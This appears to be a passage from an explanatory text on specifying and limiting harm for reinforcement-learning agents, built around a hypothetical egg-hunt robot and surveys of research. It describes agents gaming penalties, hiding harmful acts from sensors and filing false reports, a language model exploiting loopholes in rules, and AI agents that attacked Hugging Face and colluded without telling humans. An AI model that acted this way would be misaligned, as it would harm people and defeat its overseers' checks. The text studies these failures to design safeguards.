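Suppose the robot shoves a child, who grazes a knee, but the child was about to trip over a garden hose and graze the same knee anyway. The child would have been no better off without the shove, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. If there were two robots, each could say that the other would have shoved the child anyway. One of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned similarly when it justified carrying on partly by the fact that its peers were doing the same.

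Beckers and colleagues solve this by keeping some facts as they were while changing the action. The hose didn't trip anybody. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the shove, the child is unhurt, so the shove caused the injury. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion by excluding the shove's effect through the hose, which was to keep the child from tripping.

It is harder to judge a robot that knocks a toddler over to stop the toddler falling into a pond. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that cannot stop before it hits a stationary car, so it steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. They call this harm but not *strict harm*, because hitting the other car would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified, but Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. Compared with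 that option, steering into the fence did strictly harm him.

Bob and the manufacturer can agree on the definition and still disagree about which alternatives to consider, so the robot's designer has to list them. If the robot had time to call a parent or roll between the toddler and the water, knocking the toddler down is hard to justify. Mill thought that anyone may seize a person who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them. If harm was possible but not certain, he would only warn an adult, but he made an exception for children.

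### Harm by omission

The robot might also see the toddler heading for the pond and go on collecting eggs. Under a fair-play baseline that includes no rescues, it has failed to help but has done no harm. In a standard example, a man keeps golf clubs that he had thought of giving to a friend. Most people would not say he harmed the friend. But as Richens and colleagues point out, a shop clerk who keeps clubs that a customer has paid for does harm the customer. If the parents asked the robot to watch the toddler, the baseline includes a rescue, so ignoring the toddler is harmful.

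Holding facts fixed gave the right answer about the hose, but it can give a strange one about omissions. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sharpshooter then kills. If the officer had gone, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier, so the officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, the rescue succeeds, and the definition from Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer harmed the soldier, which is hard to accept. The robot's designer can avoid the problem by applying the test only to what the robot does and writing a separate rule about when it must help.

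### A small risk of serious injury

A toddler is again sitting on the robot's path. Squeezing past instead of taking the detour would gain the robot 0.8 of an egg, but has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking the toddler's arm. If a broken arm lowers the toddler's utility by 1,000 units, the expected harm is only 0.1. An engineer who weighed the two numbers would let the robot squeeze past, which would break about a hundred arms across a million gardens.

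People are inconsistent about small risks of harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. With the utilities they assign, going slower gives higher expected utility and lower expected harm, yet in their example buyers prefer the faster car. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people treat a familiar small risk as zero and exaggerate one that is new and frightening. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

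A model that replaces each probability with a weight may describe how parents feel about the robot, but it is a poor basis for a safety limit. If a designer rounded a one-in-10,000 risk down to zero, the hundred broken arms would still happen.

A limit on the expected harm itself avoids this. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes such a limit for software that helps an expert make predictions. Harm occurs when the expert would have been right alone but makes a wrong prediction using the software. The user chooses a bound between 0 and 1, and the method looks for all the software settings that keep the average harm below that bound.

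Average harm can be low even when the risk is concentrated on one person, such as a slow toddler whom the robot brushes past in every hunt. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty when a policy harms some identifiable group much more than the average, and a group can be a single person. For the hunt, it is simpler to set the limit for each child separately.

A strict limit on harm doesn't have to reduce the benefit much. Richens and colleagues studied a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole based on clinical trials. A dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

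### When moral theories disagree

Somebody still has to choose the baseline and the acceptable risk, and researchers often leave their choices unstated. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning and found that, in most of the papers, researchers did not explicitly state which moral standard they used.

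In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) studied what an agent could do when its designers can't agree on a moral theory. They give each theory a *credence*, the degree of belief that it is right, which could come from the designer or from a survey of the people affected. In their experiments, utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while a form of deontology counts only harm the agent itself causes.

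They built four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for between one and ten people, and in the basic version the agent can divert it towards a single bystander. In the second version, the agent can divert the trolley towards two people or push a large man into its path. The third adds a guard the agent must lie to before it can reach the man, and the fourth adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

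The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's scores by its credence and add the results. But the scores have no common unit. When Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied deontology's scores by ten, which leaves its preferences unchanged, the agent made different choices.

They therefore used *Nash voting*, which gives each theory the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions during an episode and scales those votes by the theory's credence. Competing voting agents, one for each theory, learn how to spend the budgets. In the basic version, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track, and the overall agent almost never took a compromise when one was available. Both problems were less severe when the voting agents had to save votes for a later decision or did not know which opponent they faced.

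In *variance voting*, the theories can't vote tactically. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

$C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $Q_i(a)$ is the expected total score of action $a$ under that theory, $\mu_i$ is the average of $Q_i$ over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ measures the typical spread of the theory's scores. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ prevents a theory from having more influence just because its scores are on a larger scale.

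With five people on the main track, the version with the large man has these scores:

| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If this were the only decision the agent faced, both theories would have the same spread, so we could weight the scores by credence and add them directly. With equal credences, diverting the trolley scores −1.5 and the other two actions score −2.5 each. Neither theory ranks diverting first, but it has the highest total whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. Variance voting also produced this compromise in the experiments, and it gave more weight to utilitarianism as the number of people on the track rose.

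Its weakness appeared when the researchers added the doomsday action to the basic version. Neither theory ever favored this action, but it widened utilitarianism's spread more than deontology's. This weakened the utilitarian vote on everything else, and the agent then often did nothing where it would previously have diverted the trolley. The worlds were tiny and each variant was trained only once, so the results illustrate how the voting schemes behave but are weak evidence of how well they would work in a real garden.

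The theories agree about the main case in the hunt. A utilitarian objects to shutting a child in the shed because the child loses far more than the robot gains, and a deontologist objects because the robot itself would be doing the harm. They might disagree about whether the robot may push one child over to stop a falling branch from hitting three. The parents could settle a question like that by a vote, but they shouldn't put the prohibitions they all accept to a vote. Otherwise, giving the robot one more possible action could change whether it shuts a child in the shed.

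### A specification for the hunt

The parents of all the children should agree on the limits, because the robot's owner has a stake in how many eggs it collects. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Who is protected.** Everyone in the garden or within earshot, including people who aren't hunting. The robot must meet the limits for each person separately, and a gain for one child cannot make up for harm to another.
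2. **From what.** Injury, confinement, deception, theft of eggs already in a basket, and any fright that drives a person out of the garden. Losing a race to an egg isn't on the list.
3. **Against which baseline.** A fair hunt in which the robot picks up at most one egg a minute from the ground and everyone stays unhurt and free to move. Accidents count as harm. It is no excuse that something else would have hurt the child anyway.
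4. **At what level of risk.** The robot may never choose a plan that relies on doing anything in item 2. For accidents, the chance that the robot seriously injures a given person must stay below one in a million per hunt.
5. **When it must help.** If a child is in danger, the robot stops collecting and sounds an alarm. It may take hold of the child only if a warning would come too late, and must use no more force than it needs.

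The robot may compete fairly, even though each child then finds 1.5 fewer eggs than in a hunt without the robot. It may not shove a child, even one who was about to trip over the hose, or make a toddler scream to empty the garden. It also has to go around the toddler on the path and finish with 5.2 eggs, because not doing so would carry a one in 10,000 chance of a broken arm, which is a hundred times the limit.

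If 10,000 families each held one hunt a year with four children, the limit would allow one serious injury to a child about every 25 years. Some parents will find that too high. They can lower the limit, but they can't set it to zero and still let a heavy machine move among small children.

The list avoids the word "harm" where possible. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-defined ones. An engineer can check whether a child is in the shed without defining harm, and then build that check into training as a penalty or a constraint. "Deception" and "fright" are harder to check, and the robot may have to learn from examples what the parents mean by them.

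## Adding penalties and constraints

The most direct repair is to replace the zero in front of $h$, the number of children hurt. If the designer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each one, the reward becomes

$$R = e - \lambda h.$$

Choosing $\lambda$ is the difficult part. This table is for the hunt with thirty eggs and no deadline, where each child put out of the hunt counts as one harm.

| Children removed | Eggs gained over honest play | Gain per child | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 4 |
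|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 5.67 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 16 | 4 |

Honest play is best only if the penalty for each shove is above 3.5. A designer who checked only a single shove would see a gain of half an egg and might think a penalty of 1 was enough. With that penalty, the robot would still remove all four children and score 16 after penalties, compared with 6 for playing fair.

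A penalty of 1 can also hide the fault from a tester. The first removal lowers the score by half a point, so a robot that learns by trial and error may never settle on hurting a child, as in the fifteen-egg garden, but a planner that looks ahead to the end of the hunt still removes everyone.

The penalty needed also changes with the garden. With $N$ eggs and $n$ children, and as long as removing everyone brings the largest gain per child, it is

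$$\lambda > \frac{N}{n+1} - \frac{n+1}{2}.$$

With sixty eggs and four children, the threshold rises to 9.5. With thirty eggs and one child it is 14, because the robot gets 15 eggs by sharing and 29 by removing its only rival. A penalty of 5 therefore works for thirty eggs and four children but fails if only one child takes part. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a preprint on agents that put people's welfare before their own reward, gives the general condition. A fixed penalty can be enough if the agent's possible gain has a limit and the penalty exceeds that limit.

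A penalty of a million points for hurting a child can leave the robot with nothing to gain by joining the hunt. A heavy machine moving among children might have a one in a million chance each minute of hurting one by accident. The expected penalty is then one point a minute, which cancels the point the robot earns for the egg it collects in that time.

So far, the penalty has applied to every harm. If a sensor detects a removal only with probability $p$, the robot's expected penalty is $p\lambda$, so $p\lambda$ has to exceed 3.5. A sensor that detects one removal in four needs a penalty above 14, and one that detects one in a hundred needs a penalty above 350. The robot can also influence $p$ by choosing where to act. If the sensor is a camera on the patio, $p$ is zero behind the shed, so no penalty is large enough to deter a removal there.

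False alarms make things worse. Suppose the penalty is 400, the sensor registers one removal in a hundred, and in one out of every 200 minutes of fair play it reports a harm that never happened. The robot then loses an average of 2 points per minute of fair play, so fair play scores $6 - 12 = -6$. Standing still scores zero. The false alarms stop once no children are left, so removing all four scores $20 - 16 = 4$. Removing the children is therefore the robot's best option, even though the penalty is a hundred times the 4 that would have worked with a perfect sensor.

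### Penalising change in general

A penalty on $h$ covers only the harms the designer thought to count. *Impact measures* penalise changes to the surroundings in general, so the designer doesn't have to list everything the robot might damage.

One such measure is *relative reachability*, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define as

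$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s'_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\; 0\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $s'_t$ is a baseline state, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $\rho(x; s)$ is how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. If the robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, so $d$ goes up. The designer subtracts a multiple of $d$ from the reward, so a robot making an omelette will still break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

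The choice of baseline can cause new problems. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, their agent took a dish off the conveyor belt in a simulated sushi restaurant to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. In the garden, the children make an irreversible change whenever they put eggs in their baskets, so a robot with this baseline could reduce its penalty by shutting them in the shed. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step.

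*Attainable utility preservation* looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could get for goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Five randomly chosen goals were enough for good results. In one small grid world, a person paced back and forth between the agent and its destination, and avoiding a collision was not part of the agent's task.

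Because the formula uses the absolute change, it also penalises gains in ability. This is useful in the egg hunt, where an empty garden would leave the robot better able to pursue many goals. But the penalty can be weighted too heavily. When Turner and colleagues set the weight above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the destination would have ended the episode and, with it, the agent's ability to pursue any other goal.

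Both measures depend on what the robot can do afterwards, so they count harm to a child, like damage to a wheelbarrow, only if it changes the robot's options. A version of relative reachability that counts only irreversible changes gives no penalty for locking four children in the shed if the robot can unlock it again. Neither measure penalizes bruising a child's arm, because the bruise doesn't affect the robot's options.

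The measures are also hard to calculate outside toy worlds. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every state with every other. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that impact measures have remained limited to settings such as grid worlds, partly because the agent must observe the full state of its surroundings.

### Setting a limit on harm

Instead of guessing a price for harm, the designer can state how much of it is acceptable:

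$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t e_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t h_t\Big] \le d.$$

The robot looks for the policy $\pi$ that collects the most eggs among those whose expected harm is at most $d$. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process.

A common way to solve it, the *multiplier method*, brings back the penalty but adjusts it automatically. The robot finds its best policy for the current penalty, a program measures the average harm $H$ that this policy causes, and the penalty changes to

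$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(H - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment.

Let $d$ be zero and $\eta$ be one quarter, and start with no penalty. In the first round the robot removes four children, so the penalty rises to 1. It removes four more in each of the next three rounds, which raises the penalty to 4. Honest play is then best, so the measured harm is zero and the penalty stops rising. With sixty eggs, the penalty would keep rising until it reached 10. Nobody has to work out the thresholds of 3.5 and 9.5 for this procedure to work. But the robot removes sixteen children before the penalty passes the first threshold and would remove forty before it passed the second, so it should do this part of its training in simulation.

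The method is less reassuring when $d$ is above zero. Suppose the designer accepts an average of 0.1 children removed per hunt, imagining a mishap that removes one child in every ten hunts. That would raise the robot's average from 6 eggs to 6.05. But the best policy under this limit is to remove all four children in one hunt out of forty and none in the rest. This also averages 0.1 children per hunt, and it raises the robot's average to 6.35 eggs.

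The multiplier method falls into the same cycle if it adjusts the penalty after every hunt. Each fair hunt lowers the penalty by 0.025. Once the penalty drops below 3.5, the robot removes everyone, which raises the penalty by 0.975, and 39 fair hunts bring it back down.

Separate limits for each child don't prevent this, because each child still faces only a one in forty chance of removal per hunt. The parents' specification deals with it by forbidding any plan that relies on harming someone and allowing a small risk only for accidents. Even then, if moving faster brings in more eggs, the robot will speed up until its accident risk reaches the limit.

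Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty weight in a similar way while an agent runs, raising it after a violation and lowering it after a safe step. They prove that the long-run violation rate stays within a chosen target, which is again a guarantee about an average.

### Ethics first, eggs second

A designer who wants no deliberate harm at all can rank avoiding harm above collecting eggs. The robot considers only the policies that do the least harm, then picks the one that collects the most eggs. Honest play and standing still both remove nobody, and honest play collects more eggs, so the robot plays honestly.

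An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes a single number, so it can't follow this ranking directly. Rodríguez Soto's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), gets the same effect by adding an ethical reward to the agent's own reward and calculating how heavily to weight it. The aim is an environment where behaving ethically also earns the most reward.

The calculation has three steps, shown here for the thirty-egg garden. The first is to find the plans that could be best for some weight. The only two are honest play, which collects 6 eggs, and removing all four children, which collects 20. To qualify, a plan that removes two children would need at least 13 eggs, halfway between 6 and 20, but it collects 7.67. The second step is to choose the ethical plan, which is honest play. The third is to find the weight above which honest play beats removing all four children.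 Removing them collects 14 more eggs than honest play, so any weight above $14/4 = 3.5$ is enough.

This is why the robot's best plan is never in the middle rows of the penalty table. As the penalty rises, the best plan switches directly from removing everyone to removing no one.

Rodríguez Soto proved that the method always produces an environment with the desired property, and tested it on a conversational agent that surveys people playing a game. The agent had to get as much information as possible while asking its questions respectfully, and it learned to do both. Vishwanath and colleagues' review describes another test from the same team, a "public civility game" in which rubbish blocks the agent's way and it has to carry the rubbish to a bin instead of throwing it at someone else.

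The guarantee applies only to the best policy in the environment used to calculate the weight. A weight of 4 is safe with thirty eggs but far too small with sixty. A robot halfway through training may also do harm that the best policy would avoid.

A strict ranking also handles small risks badly. If moving carries even a tiny chance of an accident, standing still always does less expected harm than hunting, so the number of eggs never affects the robot's choice. The designer needs to set a threshold below which a risk counts as acceptable, and let the robot choose among the acceptable options by the number of eggs it expects to collect.

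### Blocking actions

A filter takes forbidden actions off the list before the robot chooses, so it can't trade a harm for any number of eggs.

Balogh built a filter for an agent's actions in a small simulated world. The agent earns reward for its own task, while people become thirsty and ask it for water. The filter gives each action a grade between 0 and 1. An action gets a low grade if, after taking it, the agent could no longer guarantee that it would avoid serious harm, even by choosing well from then on. The filter permits only actions with a grade of at least 0.5. If every action falls below that, it permits only those with the highest grade.

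The grade has to take later steps into account. Suppose someone has asked for water, the agent has two steps left to provide it, and the water is poisoned. If the agent spends one step on its own task, nobody is harmed in that step, but the one remaining step isn't enough to replace the water and serve it. The delay gets a grade of 1 if only its immediate effect counts, but 0.2 when later steps are included, and the filter then permits only replacing the water now.

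When Balogh removed this lookahead, the agent let avoidable harm happen. In an experiment where agents using the full method also chose what to say to people, they caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the worlds were tiny. In the water world, 27 combinations of situation and action covered everything that mattered. Balogh claims no guarantee for worlds that nobody has described in advance.

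An egg-hunt filter could fail in the same way if it checked only the next second. It would let a robot keep rolling down a slope towards a toddler until a collision was a second away, when the brakes might be unable to stop the robot in time. The filter would need to take the robot's braking distance into account and block the roll much earlier.

### Why lists of forbidden acts fail

Suppose the filter blocks every shove. The reward still makes an empty garden worth fourteen extra eggs, so the robot looks for another way to empty the garden.

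Two minutes into the hunt, the parents call everyone out for lemonade. The robot has two eggs, and 20 are still on the ground. If it locks the gate while the children are outside, it finishes with 22 eggs, two more than it got by shoving. The designer bans locking gates, and the next robot frightens the toddler in the first minute. The children pick up four eggs before their parents hurry them indoors, and the robot collects the other 26.

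A larger penalty for shoving would have changed nothing, because neither robot shoved anyone. In the earlier formula, $p$ is zero for both plans, so $p\lambda$ is zero for any $\lambda$.

The parents' specification is stronger because it rules out results, such as confinement, instead of particular acts. It therefore covers a jammed latch as well as a locked gate. But parents might still disagree about whether the robot breaks the rules if it truthfully tells the children that there is cake next door. The children would leave happily, with no injury, confinement, deception, theft or fright, and the robot would have the garden to itself.

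Rules written for people have gaps of the same kind. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model trained only to score well would find such gaps. They built 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32, they took real rules whose loopholes had led to amendments and deleted the amendments. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those loopholes into invented worlds.

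The model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan in ordinary prose. A second model predicted the plan's outcome and scored it. Nobody asked the first model to look for loopholes. Each time it found one, the program added a rule against it, and any later plan that broke an added rule earned no reward.

In the 32 settings based on real rules, the model's plans exploited 61.25% of the gaps that the deleted amendments had closed. One setting rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's plan used "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller buys a cheaper flight to somewhere further on and gets off at the stopover. The plan also included taking only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. Keeping the accounts separate lowers the chance of detection, just as moving behind the shed does for the robot.

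Training was responsible for less of this than the headline figure suggests. When Liu and colleagues had the untrained model write the same number of plans, it found 53.75% of the gaps. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, 60.6% to 52.1%. The real loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have learned about them before this training. The experiment shows that a model can use existing knowledge to produce a working plan without being asked for loopholes, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to do this.

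Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the scoring by as much as twenty. The model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found nearly as many. These penalties applied to outcomes such as a suspended account, so a plan that avoids suspension isn't penalized, however large the penalty is. The delay also fits the arithmetic in the egg hunt, where a penalty of 1 made the first removal not worthwhile but left the harmful plan in place.

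Adding rules also failed to stop the model from finding loopholes. In a longer run of 100 rounds, it found 65 distinct loopholes in the airline setting, while the program added 54 rules. In many later plans, the model reused an old trick, reworded to fit the new rules. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to judge its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% as exploitative, so the parents shouldn't rely on the robot to report gaps in its instructions.

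All of this happened in simulation, where one language model scored the plans and matched them to gaps. In a sample of 100 matching decisions, 93 agreed with the human verdict. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could run such a search on a new rule before it takes effect. The parents could do the same with their rules in a simulated garden.

### Changing what harm pays

The designer can also leave the list alone and change the hunt so that harm stops paying. Suppose the watching adults notice each removal with probability $q$ and, when they do, put the robot out of the hunt for good. A robot that starts by removing all four children gets its twenty eggs only if nobody notices any of the removals, so it can expect

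$$20\,(1-q)^4.$$

This falls below the 6 eggs from honest play once $q$ is above about 0.26. The threshold is about 0.30 with sixty eggs and stays below 0.34 with any number of eggs. A fixed penalty had to rise from 3.5 to 9.5 for the sixty-egg garden. Expulsion scales better because the robot loses all the eggs it could still have collected, and that loss grows with the number of eggs. With fewer children, the adults have to notice a larger share of the removals, but noticing half is always enough.

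The calculation assumes that the adults are watching and judge correctly. Where many agents work in one place, there may be nobody to watch them all. One option is to let the agents report each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tried this in three simulated settings, in which agents competed to sell products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had written rules, and an agent could report others for breaking them.

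Half the agents were meant to behave well and half badly. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the bad ones by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to selling or fishing. They produced others by instructing them to win at all costs, and some of these instructions also suggested misusing the reports.

In the simplest version, any report removed its target at once. Bad agents, including some that hadn't been trained or instructed to do so, filed false reports against competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as these bad ones. In the egg hunt, the equivalent is a button that lets any player send another one home. An egg-counting robot would press it four times instead of using the shed.

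In the fishing setting, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the rewards, because a marketing agent benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not, while a fishing agent benefits most when those who are emptying the lake are removed.

A small model that checked each report before acting on it improved the results in all twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked very well against agents explicitly instructed to misuse the system. But this rule treated honest mistakes the same as lies, and in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random.

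The most dependable version kept a reputation for each agent:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}.$$

Here $v$ is the number of valid reports the agent has made, $f$ is the number of false ones, and $k$ sets how severely a false report counts. Every agent starts with a reputation of two thirds. With $k = 3$, one false report cuts that to a third, a second to a sixth and a third to less than a tenth. The system checks an accusation only when its accusers' reputations add up to at least two thirds, so a new agent can trigger a check alone, but a proven liar needs others to join the accusation. Each further false report carries a heavier penalty than the one before, so an agent can't keep its standing by mixing lies with honest reports. This version came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations.

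The method depends on agents having a reason to report one another. These agents were competitors, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were helping each other, and none of them told a human. The person harmed may also be unable to report anything, if she is two years old or doesn't know that the robot sent her friends away. Ye and Steinhardt note that a clever agent could target the model that checks the reports, but they did not test this.

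### Comparing the methods

There is little direct evidence about which method works best. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams seldom used the same test settings and usually compared their systems with ones that weren't designed to behave ethically. The Easter egg hunt at least lets researchers compare methods in the same setting.

| Method | What the designer needs to know | How it can fail in the hunt |
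|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each harm | Which harms to count, the most the robot can gain per harm, and the chance of detection | A penalty that works with thirty eggs is too small with sixty |
| Impact measure | The full state of the garden and what would have happened otherwise | Locking children in a shed may not count, because the robot can unlock it |
| Limit on average harm | An acceptable average and a reliable count of harms | The robot saves up its allowance and removes all four children at once |
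| Ethics first, with a calculated weight | What every plan would score in that garden | Somebody changes the garden and keeps the old weight |
| Action filter | What each action leads to, several steps ahead | The robot empties the garden in a way the filter doesn't cover |
| Expulsion after a report | Which reports are true | The robot gets a rival expelled with a false report |

For this hunt, a filter should block the deliberate harms in the parents' specification, since the parents don't want the robot to commit them whatever the reward. Accidents need a limit on risk, because no filter can reduce that risk to zero while the robot moves among children. An adult who can end the robot's hunt gives some protection against plans nobody foresaw. Unlike a report button, this doesn't give the robot a new way to remove its rivals. The adult should sit where they can see the whole garden, including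 behind the shed.

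## Teaching the agent to take others into account

A filter or a penalty keeps the robot from benefiting from some methods of emptying the garden, but the robot still gains from an empty garden and will use any method the designer missed. The designer could instead give the robot a reason to want the children to do well.

### A share in the children's eggs

The simplest version rewards the robot for the children's eggs as well as its own. Let $c$ be the number of eggs the children collect between them, and $w$ the weight the designer puts on those eggs:

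$$R = e + w\,c$$

All thirty eggs end up in somebody's basket, so $c = 30 - e$ and the reward becomes $30w + (1-w)\,e$.

| Weight $w$ | Play fair | Remove all four children | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 27.6 | 29 | 27 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 54 | 40 | 60 |

If the weight on the children's eggs is below 1, an egg in the robot's basket is worth more than an egg in a child's, so the robot still removes everyone. If the weight is above 1, the robot scores highest by standing still. At exactly 1, removing everyone, standing still and playing fair all score the same, so the robot has no reason to prefer playing fair.

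Counting only the children's eggs ignores the injury to a child who lands in the shed. Suppose the reward instead counts each child's utility, which we set earlier at the number of eggs minus ten for an injury. Removing all four children now scores $20 + w(10 - 40)$, and fair play scores $6 + 24w$. Fair play is the best plan for any weight $w$ between about 0.26 and 1.

This weight works in more gardens than a fixed penalty does. Its lower limit rises to 0.49 with sixty eggs and to 0.58 with thirty eggs and one child. A weight of 0.9 is therefore safe in all three gardens, while a penalty of 4 was safe in only one. The weight lowers the agent's score for injuries and also shrinks the gain from causing them. At 0.9, an egg taken from a child adds only a tenth of a point.

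But the robot can still lock the gate while the children are out drinking lemonade. The designer's measure of welfare leaves out confinement, just as the egg count left out the children. Nobody is hurt, and the robot finishes with 22 eggs and the children with 8. At a weight of 0.9, this scores 29.2, compared with 27.6 for fair play.

### What people can do once the agent has finished

A broader measure is how well other people can get on after the agent has done its task. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add this to the reward on the agent's last step:

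$$r = \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward and $s'$ is the state in which it finishes. Each $V$ is one possible account of how much reward others can expect from that state onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability that the account is right. Before the final step, the agent gets only $\alpha_1 r_1$. The designer sets the two "caring coefficients", $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The agent ignores everyone else if $\alpha_2 = 0$ and ignores its own reward if $\alpha_1 = 0$.

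Impact measures depend on what the agent could do afterwards, whereas this formula depends on what the children could do. A child in the shed can't play, eat lunch or go home, so $V$ is low even if the designer never foresaw that case.

If the reward comes only at the end and the others' prospects are bad enough to lower it, the agent can avoid the loss by never finishing. For example, a robot that had shut the children in the shed could leave one egg on the lawn forever. Alamdari and colleagues prove that never finishing can't be the best plan if the agent is penalized for every step, doesn't discount later rewards, and always has some way to finish.

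They also offer a version that replaces $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving people worse off than they were at the start, but gains none for leaving them better off.

The same idea fixes the shared egg count. The baseline is a fair share of six eggs, and eggs a child collects beyond six don't count. With a weight of 1.1, the plans score as follows.

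| Plan | Robot's eggs | Children's eggs that count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play fair | 6 | 24 | 32.4 |
| Remove all four children | 20 | 10 | 31 |
| Lock the gate | 22 | 8 | 30.8 |
| Make the toddler scream | 26 | 4 | 30.4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 24 | 26.4 |

The same option scores highest with any weight above 1. Each egg the robot takes beyond its own share comes out of some child's share, so the penalty for taking it is larger than the reward. Standing still doesn't raise the robot's score either, because extra eggs for the children no longer count. The designer gets this result without having to foresee the gate or the scream.

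The designer has to know the fair share. If somebody hides sixty eggs and leaves the cap at six, the robot scores 61 for removing everyone and 38.4 for playing fair. The reward also doesn't protect the toddler on the path, because the toddler collects no eggs. The robot still gains 0.8 of an egg by going straight through the toddler, so the reward needs a separate term for injury here too. That term must not let the robot offset an injury with a gift. Alamdari and colleagues point out that even their cautious version might let an agent cause damage and then do just enough good to balance it.

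They tested their rewards in a small grid world where agents fetch tools and materials to build things. Changing the coefficients made the agent more self-centred or more selfless. The agent doesn't need to know who the others are, but someone has to list the things that might be good for them. The method also assumes that the others follow fixed policies, whereas children would change their tactics once they saw what the robot was doing.

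The designer can give each person a separate coefficient, but anyone the designer leaves out then has a coefficient of zero. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved as if they had a high coefficient for one another and a very low one for everyone else.

### Considerate agents among selfish ones

An agent that takes others into account may meet one that doesn't. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) paired learning agents in three games. They ran each game for 10,000 rounds and repeated every pairing 100 times. In each round, both agents chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

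In one of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. A selfish agent learned from these points, while the other agents learned from rewards based on moral theories.

| Agent | What it learns from | Result against the selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | Both defect |
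| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | It cooperates and the other defects |
| Deontological | A loss of 5 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated | It cooperates and the other defects |
| Kindness | A gain of 5 for cooperating | It cooperates and the other defects |
| Equality | A higher reward the closer the two scores are | Both defect |

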